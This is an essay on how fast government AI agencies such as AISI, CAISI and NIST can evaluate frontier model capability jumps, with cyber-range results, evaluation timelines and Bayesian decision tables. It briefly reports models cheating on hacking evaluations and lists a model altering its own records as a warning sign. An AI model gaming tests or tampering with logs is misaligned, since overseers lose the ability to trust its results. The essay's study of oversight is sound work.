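The length of the notice clock is unknown in every case because developers rarely say when they first measured something or when they told a government. The closest estimate is for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that the company made an early version available to its own staff on 24 February, after a review of the model's behaviour. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and had talked to US officials before then. If the notice clock started on 24 February, it ran for less than six weeks for the US government, but it could have started earlier.

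The oldest cases are from 2024. The British and American agencies, both then called AI Safety Institutes, agreed that April to test models together and published reports on two of them before the end of the year, according to AISI. One report came out about four weeks after Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet, and the other about two weeks after OpenAI released o1. But the agencies had tested the models before release, so officials may have had the findings well before then. The publication dates show only the latest day by which the agencies had reached their judgements.

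The public record is also a small and probably unusual sample. CAISI had published only a handful of its more than 40 evaluations even before its reports were halted in June. Open-weight models are over-represented because an agency needs nobody's permission to test them or write about them. Almost every case concerns a model that was public or about to be, and none concerns a company's result on a model it never planned to release, which is the hardest kind of result for a government to learn about. The table overstates agencies' speed if they published mainly the assessments that went smoothly, and understates it if they gave ministers quick private warnings.

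### AISI's week with Mythos Preview

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* doesn't give the date the institute received the model. The programmer Simon Willison linked to it on 14 April in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), so AISI had tested the model and published its findings within a week of the announcement, though it may have received the model before the announcement.

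AISI gave the model ten attempts at The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three attempts and averaged 22 steps across the ten. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

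Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 65%. But no earlier model had finished the exercise even once. AISI's network had no defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. AISI couldn't say whether the model would get past good defences.

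AISI could work this fast because it had built the exercise beforehand and had already tested seven other models on its cyber ranges. It would have needed much longer to judge a jump in an ability it had no existing test for.

Part of the finding was out of date about a month later. In April the model failed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial control system, but a newer version that AISI tested in May solved it. AISI had warned in April that the failure might not mean much, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of the exercise.

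### Two models that anyone could download

Open-weight models are a good test of how quickly an agency can judge a new model, because it can start on the day of release. CAISI tested two from Chinese companies, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, on servers it rented.

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published the results on 1 May. It doesn't give a start date, but the work took a month at most. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was level with leading American models released about two months earlier. CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

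Most of the disagreement came from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 44% and 60%. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw any results, so it couldn't have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score, so a faulty set-up probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

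To turn nine benchmarks into one figure, CAISI used a method from school testing which, like NIST's mixed models, estimates an ability (θ) for each model and a difficulty (δ) for each task. The model's chance of success on a task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI put the models' abilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

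GLM-5.2 is the case with the best-documented dates. According to CAISI, Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026, CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and the report came out on 17 July. The assessment was complete 22 days after release, or about 15 working days excluding two public holidays. An agency with 20 to 30 employees and other work to do could therefore judge a new model within the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows, at least when it didn't have to wait for anyone.

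CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered three areas in which it notes Z.ai had reported no results, namely hacking ability, resistance to attackers who try to take over an AI agent, and safeguards. CAISI found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and that it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

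Testing quickly made CAISI's evaluation less thorough, though. CAISI capped DeepSeek's model at 1 million weighted tokens per task on its hardest hacking test, while AISI allows up to 50 million on its own test. Low caps tend to understate newer models most, so CAISI may have misjudged the size of the gap. AISI's separate tests offer some reassurance. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them, and CAISI's figure of four months for GLM-5.2 is within that range.

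The two agencies also jointly did a quick assessment of another open-weight model, Kimi K3, in July and found that it trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. They called this finding preliminary.

### How long outside evaluators get

Closed models are harder to judge quickly because the developer decides when testing starts and often when it stops. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found in January that outside evaluators still typically got days, not weeks. AISI and the non-profit Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The American order's window is at most 30 calendar days, or 20 to 22 working days before subtracting holidays, so a developer would have to offer nearly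 all of it to meet the European standard.

Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but usually can't design new tests, build their own scaffolds or repeat failed runs. This creates a risk of false negatives, where an agency reports that a model lacks a dangerous ability because nobody had time to draw it out. Positive findings from short tests are much more reliable, since AISI needed only one completed attack to show that Mythos Preview could complete one.

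The evidence is limited because the examples are models from 2025, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that some recent evaluations had allowed more time. They also acknowledge that long tests have drawbacks. Developers have to assign staff to help, releases may slip, and the model may change so much in 20 working days that the evaluators judge a version nobody will use. The two versions of Mythos Preview, one of which failed Cooling Tower, show how much a model can change in a month.

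Better information can partly make up for a short test. OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. A check like this takes the developer minutes and could alert an evaluator to something it has missed, but it relies on the developer's honesty.

Governments sometimes don't get access to a model before its release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Neither side explained why. Only selected American organisations could use the model at the time, but the same had been true of Mythos 5, which AISI did test. AISI's ability to run tests quickly made no difference here because it had no access to the model.

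### Washington's response to Mythos

In April 2026 the American government reacted to Mythos Preview quickly in some ways and slowly in others. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest banks to an urgent meeting about cyber risk, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Many of the bankers were already in Washington for another event, which made the meeting easier to arrange. The Bank of Canada held a similar meeting three days later.

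No government had published a test of the model by then. Officials may have seen private findings, but the bankers probably relied mainly on Anthropic's own account. That may have been reasonable, since checking their defences takes little effort even if the company exaggerated.

The White House also formed an interagency task force within days. IFP says this was hasty because the government had not prepared, even though experts had warned for more than a year that models were approaching such abilities. Treasury had done little AI policy work before, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, but Bessent became one of the most active officials on the subject.

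Getting the model to its intended users took much longer. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic had briefed CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, but that CISA still did not have the model on 21 April, when more than 40 organisations did. In an email quoted by the Miami Herald, a White House budget official told agencies that the government wanted safeguards in place before giving them a modified version.

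CISA got full access around the second week of June, about nine weeks after the announcement. The White House cyber office still had not set clear rules for how the agency should use the model, according to an official cited in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). The agency was also poorly prepared to use it. It had lost about a third of its staff and had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

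The formal policy took about as long. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) describes how President Trump pulled a draft order on AI and cybersecurity hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after David Sacks warned that it might slow American companies. Neither Bessent nor the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had advance notice. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement.

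Testing a model and acting on the results can take very different amounts of time. In Britain, a finding was public within a week. In the United States, CAISI was reportedly testing the model in April, but the government took another seven or eight weeks to give the main civilian cyber defense agency access and to issue an order. A faster test would have saved a few days at most, because the delay came from negotiations, disagreement within the White House and questions about who was in charge.

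Some of that delay may have been worthwhile. Anthropic had said the model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser, so giving it to dozens of agencies without rules would have been risky. Anthropic had also agreed to hold back a public release, which gave officials time. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said the company would wait "until our officials have figured everything out". But CISA could have had access without a public release.

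The government could also act quickly when it chose to. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and on 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions (Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026)). The government also asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the broadcaster DW. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the controls ended after an evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. He didn't publish the evaluation. The decision seems to have been quick partly because CAISI, the government's own testing body, was only peripherally involved.

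### The three-day answer on cryptography

Later in 2026, another part of the Commerce Department gave a public technical judgement in three days. On 30 November, Anthropic published mathematical results about lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to withstand quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models had found the results, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). One was a new attack on problems related to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two NIST standards. On 3 December, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the research and remained confident in its standards.

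The new attack is quasi-polynomial, which means that the number of steps it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the key size but much more slowly than an exponential. This would be alarming for very large keys, but at smaller sizes the new attack can be slower than older ones. In an invented example, the best old attack on a key of size n takes 2^(0.3n) steps and the new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). At n = 512, the old attack needs about 2^154 steps and the new one 2^729, so the new attack is useless in practice. It needs fewer steps than the old one only when n is above about 7,000. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the real attack in similar terms, saying that against the current standards it needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already far from feasible.

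Experts had more than three days. Anthropic gave its results to several members of CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, on 16 November, 14 days before the group published its assessment on 30 November. NIST answered 17 days after those members first saw the work, and Anthropic may have told NIST early as well. CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2, which is not much longer. An expert body starting from scratch seems to need two or three weeks in either field.

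NIST still had several advantages that an agency judging a developer's internal evaluation result would lack. It had run the process that chose the standards, so its cryptographers had spent years studying how much computation each known attack required. AISI has a comparable team for hacking, and the American centre has a much smaller one. No agency has years of experience with newer questions, such as how much AI speeds up a company's own research.

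NIST also had outside help from CIRG. This was a newly formed panel of 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), but its members already knew the subject and one another's work. Governments could set up a similar panel for AI evaluations. Its members would need nondisclosure agreements in advance, and companies would have to accept that some members might also advise rivals.

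The proofs were written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Nobody had to trust Anthropic or repeat its work to know that the mathematics was right, so the experts could go straight to what it meant for real systems. A benchmark score can't be checked this way, because only logs or a rerun can show whether the measurement was fair. The closest equivalent in AI testing is a working attack on a piece of software, which an agency can run on its own copy. Officials could use such an attack to confirm in hours that a model had found a flaw, but not that it finds flaws in 73% of cases.

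Finally, Anthropic published the papers, so any cryptographer could look for mistakes and report them publicly. Usually only a few officials see an internal evaluation result, under confidentiality rules. Without wider scrutiny, an error might persist for months, as the faults in SWE-bench Verified did even though the benchmark was public.

NIST's question, whether its standards were still safe, was also unusually clear. It could compare the computing resources needed for the new attack with those needed for the best old one, and it didn't have to settle how the attack might develop. CIRG expects improvements in the near future but doesn't know whether they will make the standards easier to break, and Anthropic says the work lowers its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice the standards use.

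NIST also did not have to judge the AI models that found the attack. To tell whether the discovery marked a jump in capability, an official would need to know how many other problems the models had tried and failed to solve, how much users had guided them, and what the successful runs had cost. Those records belong to the company, and the published proofs don't contain them.

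## Deciding before the evidence is complete

NIST could answer quickly partly because its question was narrow. An official who receives a surprising hacking score can also narrow her question from whether the capability jump is real to what is worth doing now, given how likely the jump is to be real.

She can mistakenly conclude that a jump has happened (a false alarm) or that nothing unusual has happened (a missed jump).

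If the alarm is false, the developer loses sales, and perhaps its lead over a rival that was not delayed. The agency loses weeks of scarce staff time, companies and ministers trust it a little less, and the public waits longer for a useful model. If the agency misses a jump in capability, the public suffers most of the harm, since attackers may get the model before defenders have prepared. The developer has released the model with safeguards designed for a weaker one, and may have to withdraw it or face lawsuits. The agency loses credibility too, but only if somebody traces the harm to the model. Officials may therefore fear false alarms more than they should, because a company will complain about one within days, while some missed jumps are never discovered.

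### How much an alarm proves

Suppose one in ten of the striking results an agency receives reflects a real jump. The agency's test raises an alarm for 80% of real jumps (its power) and for 5% of the results that only look like jumps. Out of 1,000 results, it raises an alarm for 80 of the 100 real jumps and 45 of the other 900. An alarm is therefore right 80 times out of 125, or 64% of the time. An official who took the 5% error rate to mean that an alarm is 95% likely to be right would be far too confident.

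A second independent test would again flag 64 of the 80 real jumps, but only about 2 of the 45 false alarms. When both tests flag a jump, it is therefore real about 97% of the time.

Two tests are independent here if a mistake in the first doesn't make a mistake in the second more likely. Tests by the same team may well not be independent, since both might give the newer model more tokens or use tasks whose answers have leaked. AISI found cheating in all its hacking evaluations, so running two of them doesn't rule out cheating as the explanation. Suppose the second test repeats 36 of the first one's 45 false alarms, which is 80%, the same rate at which it confirms real jumps. Then 64 of the 100 double alarms are right, so the probability that a jump is real is still 64% and the second alarm has added no information. An agency should choose a second test that differs from the first wherever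 the first is most likely to be wrong, even if the second is cruder.

The answer also depends heavily on the prior, the probability of a real jump before anyone runs a test.

| Prior | After one alarm | After two independent alarms | After one test with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 72% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 46% | 93% | 1% |
| 10% | 64% | 97% | 2% |
| 25% | 84% | 99% | 7% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% | 17% |

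Nobody knows the right prior. An agency could count how many earlier reports of this kind turned out to be real, but it would have few cases to go on, and those could be out of date. Two models exceeded AISI's trend for hacking in the spring of 2026, so a prior based on 2025 would probably have been too low. The prior should be higher for a company whose last three claims held up than for one that has reported a breakthrough every month.

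Officials who disagree about the prior can still agree about what to do. If one starts at 5% and the other at 25%, a single alarm raises their estimates to 46% and 84%, but two independent alarms raise them to 93% and 99%, and the remaining disagreement hardly matters.

### What is worth doing at each probability

An action is worth taking if its cost is less than the probability of a real jump multiplied by the harm the action would prevent in that case. The lowest probability that justifies the action is therefore its cost divided by the harm prevented. The figures below are invented.

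| Action | Cost | Harm prevented if the jump is real | Worth doing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the people who defend likely targets | $1 million | $100 million | 1% |
| Ask the developer to wait two weeks | $40 million | $500 million | 8% |
| Ask the developer to wait six months | $600 million | $1.5 billion | 40% |

With a 10% prior, the warning and the two-week wait are justified before the agency runs any tests. One alarm raises the probability to 64%, which also justifies the six-month wait. A test with no alarm lowers it to about 2%, which justifies only the warning. These results are sensitive to the guesses about harm, which nobody can estimate well. If a two-week wait would prevent only $250 million of harm, it is justified only when the probability is above 16%, so the official should run a test before asking for it.

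The same figures give the value of a test. Without a test, an official with a 10% prior shouldn't ask for a six-month wait. With one, she gets an alarm 12.5% of the time, and asking for the wait after an alarm gains an average of 0.64 × $1.5 billion − $600 million, or $360 million. The test is therefore worth 0.125 × $360 million, or $45 million, to that decision alone. The replication described earlier would cost about $0.3 million, including tokens and four weeks of work by ten people.

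Britain took a low-risk step of this kind in April 2026. AISI published its evaluation of Mythos Preview on 13 April, according to the feed of the *AISI Blog*. Two days later, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that new AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that used to require rare expertise. They could give this warning before AISI knew whether the model could get past good defences, because businesses benefit from better security even if the model turns out to be weaker than it seemed. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, similarly argued in September that testing isn't enough and that countries must build up their defences, according to Stan (2026) in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*.

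A second warning came on 29 November, when AISI's directors sent *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). In *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, the Danish journalist Fischer-Nielsen (2026) called the letter ominous and wrote that AI development had accelerated and people risked losing control. The next day Burnham cited an AISI finding that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, had sped up a lot in recent months (AIAIAI.FYI, *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can*, 2026, summarising a Reuters story). He called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

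AISI acknowledged that the evidence was incomplete. Its *Technical primer*, published the same day as Burnham's statement, calls it uncertain how far and how fast AI will take over AI research. The primer reserves "recursive self-improvement" for research that needs no human involvement and notes that people still set the priorities, so the finding presumably concerns partial automation. Burnham's immediate response also imposed little burden and could be reversed, because calling for an international principle doesn't restrict any company.

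### A four-week example

The following hypothetical sequence shows how an agency could handle the report of 40 and 64 solved hacking tasks. It uses the methods and costs described in earlier sections.

| When | Work | Stop if | Escalate if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 3 | Check the report for the contents an official needs to interpret it | The new score is no higher than the trend predicts | The report documents a success that no earlier model has managed, or the developer won't fill an important gap |
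| Rest of week 1 | Re-analyse the raw data on equal terms for both models | Even the largest gap the logs allow is ordinary progress | Even the smallest gap is above the trend, or the model has altered its own records |
| Weeks 2 and 3 | Run both models on a small set of held-back tests | The new model is on the trend and few of its runs hit the token cap | The model completes an exercise that no model has completed before |
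| Week 4 | Advise ministers, with a stated confidence | No further action is worth its cost | The advice supports a long delay, or the developer disputes it |

Stopping means filing the result and using it to update the trend. Escalating means telling a senior official the same day instead of waiting for week 4.

The agency starts with a prior of 10%. If the developer's comparison had been fair, its result would have counted as an alarm and raised the probability to 64%. But on day 2 a reader notices that the token budgets were unequal. Suppose a comparison that unfair produces false alarms 25% of the time instead of 5%. The developer's result then raises the probability only to 26%. That is enough to justify a warning and a request to wait two weeks, so the agency issues both on day 3.

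The logs arrive, and by the end of the week the analysts know the fair gap is between 0 and 18 points. This range includes no improvement and a large one, so they neither stop nor escalate, and the probability stays at about 26%.

In week 2 the agency reruns the old model on the 18 tasks it never finished, which narrows the gap to 11 points. It then gives both models 120 held-back tasks, which the developer has never seen, with three attempts at each and equal budgets. The 720 runs cost about $7,200 at $10 each. If a run takes eight hours and the developer allows 50 at once, the test takes about five days, and the agency has time to repeat any runs that break.

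If the held-back test raises an alarm, the probability rises from 26% to 85%. If it doesn't, the probability drops to 7%, and the agency can let the two-week wait expire. The agency defines what counts as an alarm before week 2, so that nobody can change the definition after seeing the scores.

In week 4, a useful note to the minister might read: "We think it is 85% likely that this model is a real jump in hacking ability." The note should also explain how much this figure depends on the agency's assumptions. The 85% assumes a prior of 10%. With the same evidence, a prior of 5% gives 73% and a prior of 25% gives 94%. All three results are above the 40% at which a six-month wait is worth asking for, so the advice is the same for each prior. The note should also list what would change the agency's mind, such as finding that some held-back tasks had leaked.

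The sequence could fit before many releases. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before a public launch. But the company would have to report its result early in that period. The sequence also works better for hacking tests than for novice studies or claims of faster in-house research, which an agency can't retest in two weeks.

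### Reporting formats and thresholds fixed in advance

Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, told The Star that what keeps her up at night is how fast the technology moves compared with the governments that have to respond to it. An agency can't slow the technology by itself, but it can respond faster, because most of the four weeks goes on things it could arrange beforehand.

A complete report would reduce the first three days to a few hours. Governments have begun to agree on good testing practice, but they have not yet agreed on a form for developers to fill in. A network of ten government members, including Britain and the United States, finished its first guidance document on evaluation in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

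In October AISI followed with guidance for developers, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It warns that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that the guidance addresses gaps that appear during training and evaluation. AISI wants to work with companies on best practice that could later become technical standards, but it is "not seeking to mandate requirements", so developers can choose not to follow the guidance.

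Some developers want more documentation than AISI requires. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any leading-edge training run that uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. OpenAI treats full safety cases, the detailed arguments used in industries such as aviation, as a goal it hasn't reached. Documents like these would exist well before a release but would help an agency only if the company sent them.

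Fixing thresholds in advance avoids a later argument about what a result means. AI companies already use them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, and that every policy in METR's original 2024 study used capability thresholds. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that recent models crossed their developers' thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that the companies responded with stronger protections. But the companies wrote those thresholds and decide when a model has crossed them.

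Government thresholds are rarer. The NSA has a classified one for hacking. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of defined risk thresholds first among ten gaps in the country's framework, along with the lack of powers to get models or halt their deployment. The committee adds that nothing guarantees any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. It wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. An agency's tests can't settle that, because somebody has to put a value on the harm to use the table of actions above.

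Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) proposes that American defence and intelligence agencies write acceptable failure rates and a minimum test procedure into their test plans, then compare the results with those rates before deploying a system. This would suit systems that the government buys, because it can refuse to deploy them. A government that only receives a developer's results would have to ask the company to respect the limits.

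The main objection is that fixed thresholds become outdated. Suppose an agency defines a hacking jump as a time horizon four times as long as today's best. If horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI once estimated, ordinary progress reaches that threshold in 9.4 months. After that, every new model sets off the alarm, so it no longer distinguishes a jump from ordinary progress. If AI speeds up research and the doubling time halves, the threshold lasts less than five months. AISI warns in its primer that such a speed-up could outpace the ability to measure capabilities and assess risks.

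The objection applies to thresholds for jumps in capability, but mostly not to thresholds for danger. The agency should define a jump relative to the trend and recalculate the trend with each new model. A model that can give expert help with a nerve agent is just as dangerous if ordinary progress produced it, so a danger threshold should stay where it is unless defences improve. The agency should set the threshold's review dates in advance so that it doesn't raise the threshold whenever a model comes close.

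### Tests, access and people

AISI has the most to work with, including simulated networks and Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did and check their interpretation against the transcript. AISI explains that it spent two years building its testing software, and that the Engineering Playbook it released in June 2026 can serve as a model for other organisations' own. A new agency could skip part of those two years, though it would still have to write its own secret tasks. AISI's pause in its riskiest hacking evaluations showed that ready-made tests aren't always available.

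The American centre built DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, with Scale. Experts wrote or selected its 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesising substances, many of which have both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best managed about 67%, FedScoop reported. They also answered most of the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous. These scores are as useful as the questions, because an official can compare a new model with them on the first day. With 600 questions, a model that scored 80% would be about five standard errors above the best so far.

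DualChem also shows how early preparation has to begin. Scale and the centre announced their partnership in February 2025 and published the benchmark 20 months later, in October 2026. An agency can't build such a test after a worrying report arrives. A high score also doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon, because answering a question about synthesis is much easier than carrying out the synthesis.

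NIST launched a more general platform, called AITE, in July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Outside organisations supply secret datasets, developers submit models, and NIST tests the models in a closed environment so that the data can't leak into training. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three starting tasks: controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), checking variants in the human genome and recognising emergencies in images. None measures a dangerous ability. NIST also posts every result with the name of the organisation that submitted the model, which would discourage companies from submitting unreleased models. But NIST plans to expand to hundreds of tasks and to add security for sensitive unclassified data, so the platform could later host tests more relevant to this problem.

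Held-back tests are more likely to leak the more often an agency uses them. If each use carries a 3% risk, the chance of at least one leak after 20 uses is 46%. The agency may not notice, because a leak raises scores just as real improvement does. It can check for leaks by splitting its tasks at random into sets and keeping one unused for comparison. If a new model does 20 points better on an old set of 100 tasks than on a fresh one, the old set has probably leaked, while a difference of 5 points could be luck. Each comparison uses up a fresh set, so somebody has to keep writing new tasks.

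NIST is working with OpenMined, a privacy technology organisation, on ways to evaluate a model when neither the test nor the model can be shared, according to ExecutiveGov. Such a method could eventually let an agency test a model on the developer's computers without showing the developer the tasks.

AISI can't test a model without access to it, and standing access is the weakest of Britain's preparations. AISI has collaboration agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reported in September that it might not get new models from the other two leading American developers. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to provide access. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write that this threatens AISI's whole way of working. Without access, the four-week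 sequence ends after week 1, and the official has to base her advice on a probability of 26%. On the invented figures, she could still justify a warning and a short wait.

Staffing is easier to arrange. The 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes allowed them to exchange expert staff, and in 2025 AISI ran exercises across government to practise coordinating faster in a crisis. The letter from AISI's directors was dated a Sunday, and an exercise would show, for example, whether anyone can reach the right minister at the weekend.

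### How repeated alarms wear out trust

Suppose the agency in the staffing example receives eight striking reports a month, or 96 a year, and a tenth of them are real jumps. If it acts on one test, it will raise about 12 alarms a year, about 4 of them false, and miss about 2 real jumps. After a few such years, companies may stop taking the alarms seriously, and ministers may stop reading them.

Requiring a second independent alarm would reduce false alarms to one every four or five years, but the agency would miss between 3 and 4 real jumps a year instead of 2. An agency worried mainly about its reputation would choose the stricter rule, even where the looser one would be better for the public.

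Someone who has seen many false alarms has good reason to doubt the next one, but will sometimes doubt a real one. In July 2026 Nextgov/FCW reported that an intrusion into a US Department of Homeland Security network had been ruled a false positive twice before anyone confirmed the breach.

An agency can limit both kinds of error by matching its response to the probability that an alarm is true. After a single alarm, it could privately warn defenders and request a short delay, which would do little harm if the alarm were false. It would reserve public statements and long delays for results that a second, different test has confirmed.

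The agency should also state probabilities and keep a record, public or at least open to parliament, of how they turned out. If about 64% of its first alarms prove real, it is doing what it promised, even though more than a third were false. With 12 alarms a year, the agency would need about two years of records before anyone could tell a true rate of 64% from one of 85%. The American centre has stopped publishing its findings, which makes such a record harder to build because outsiders would see neither the alarms nor their outcomes.
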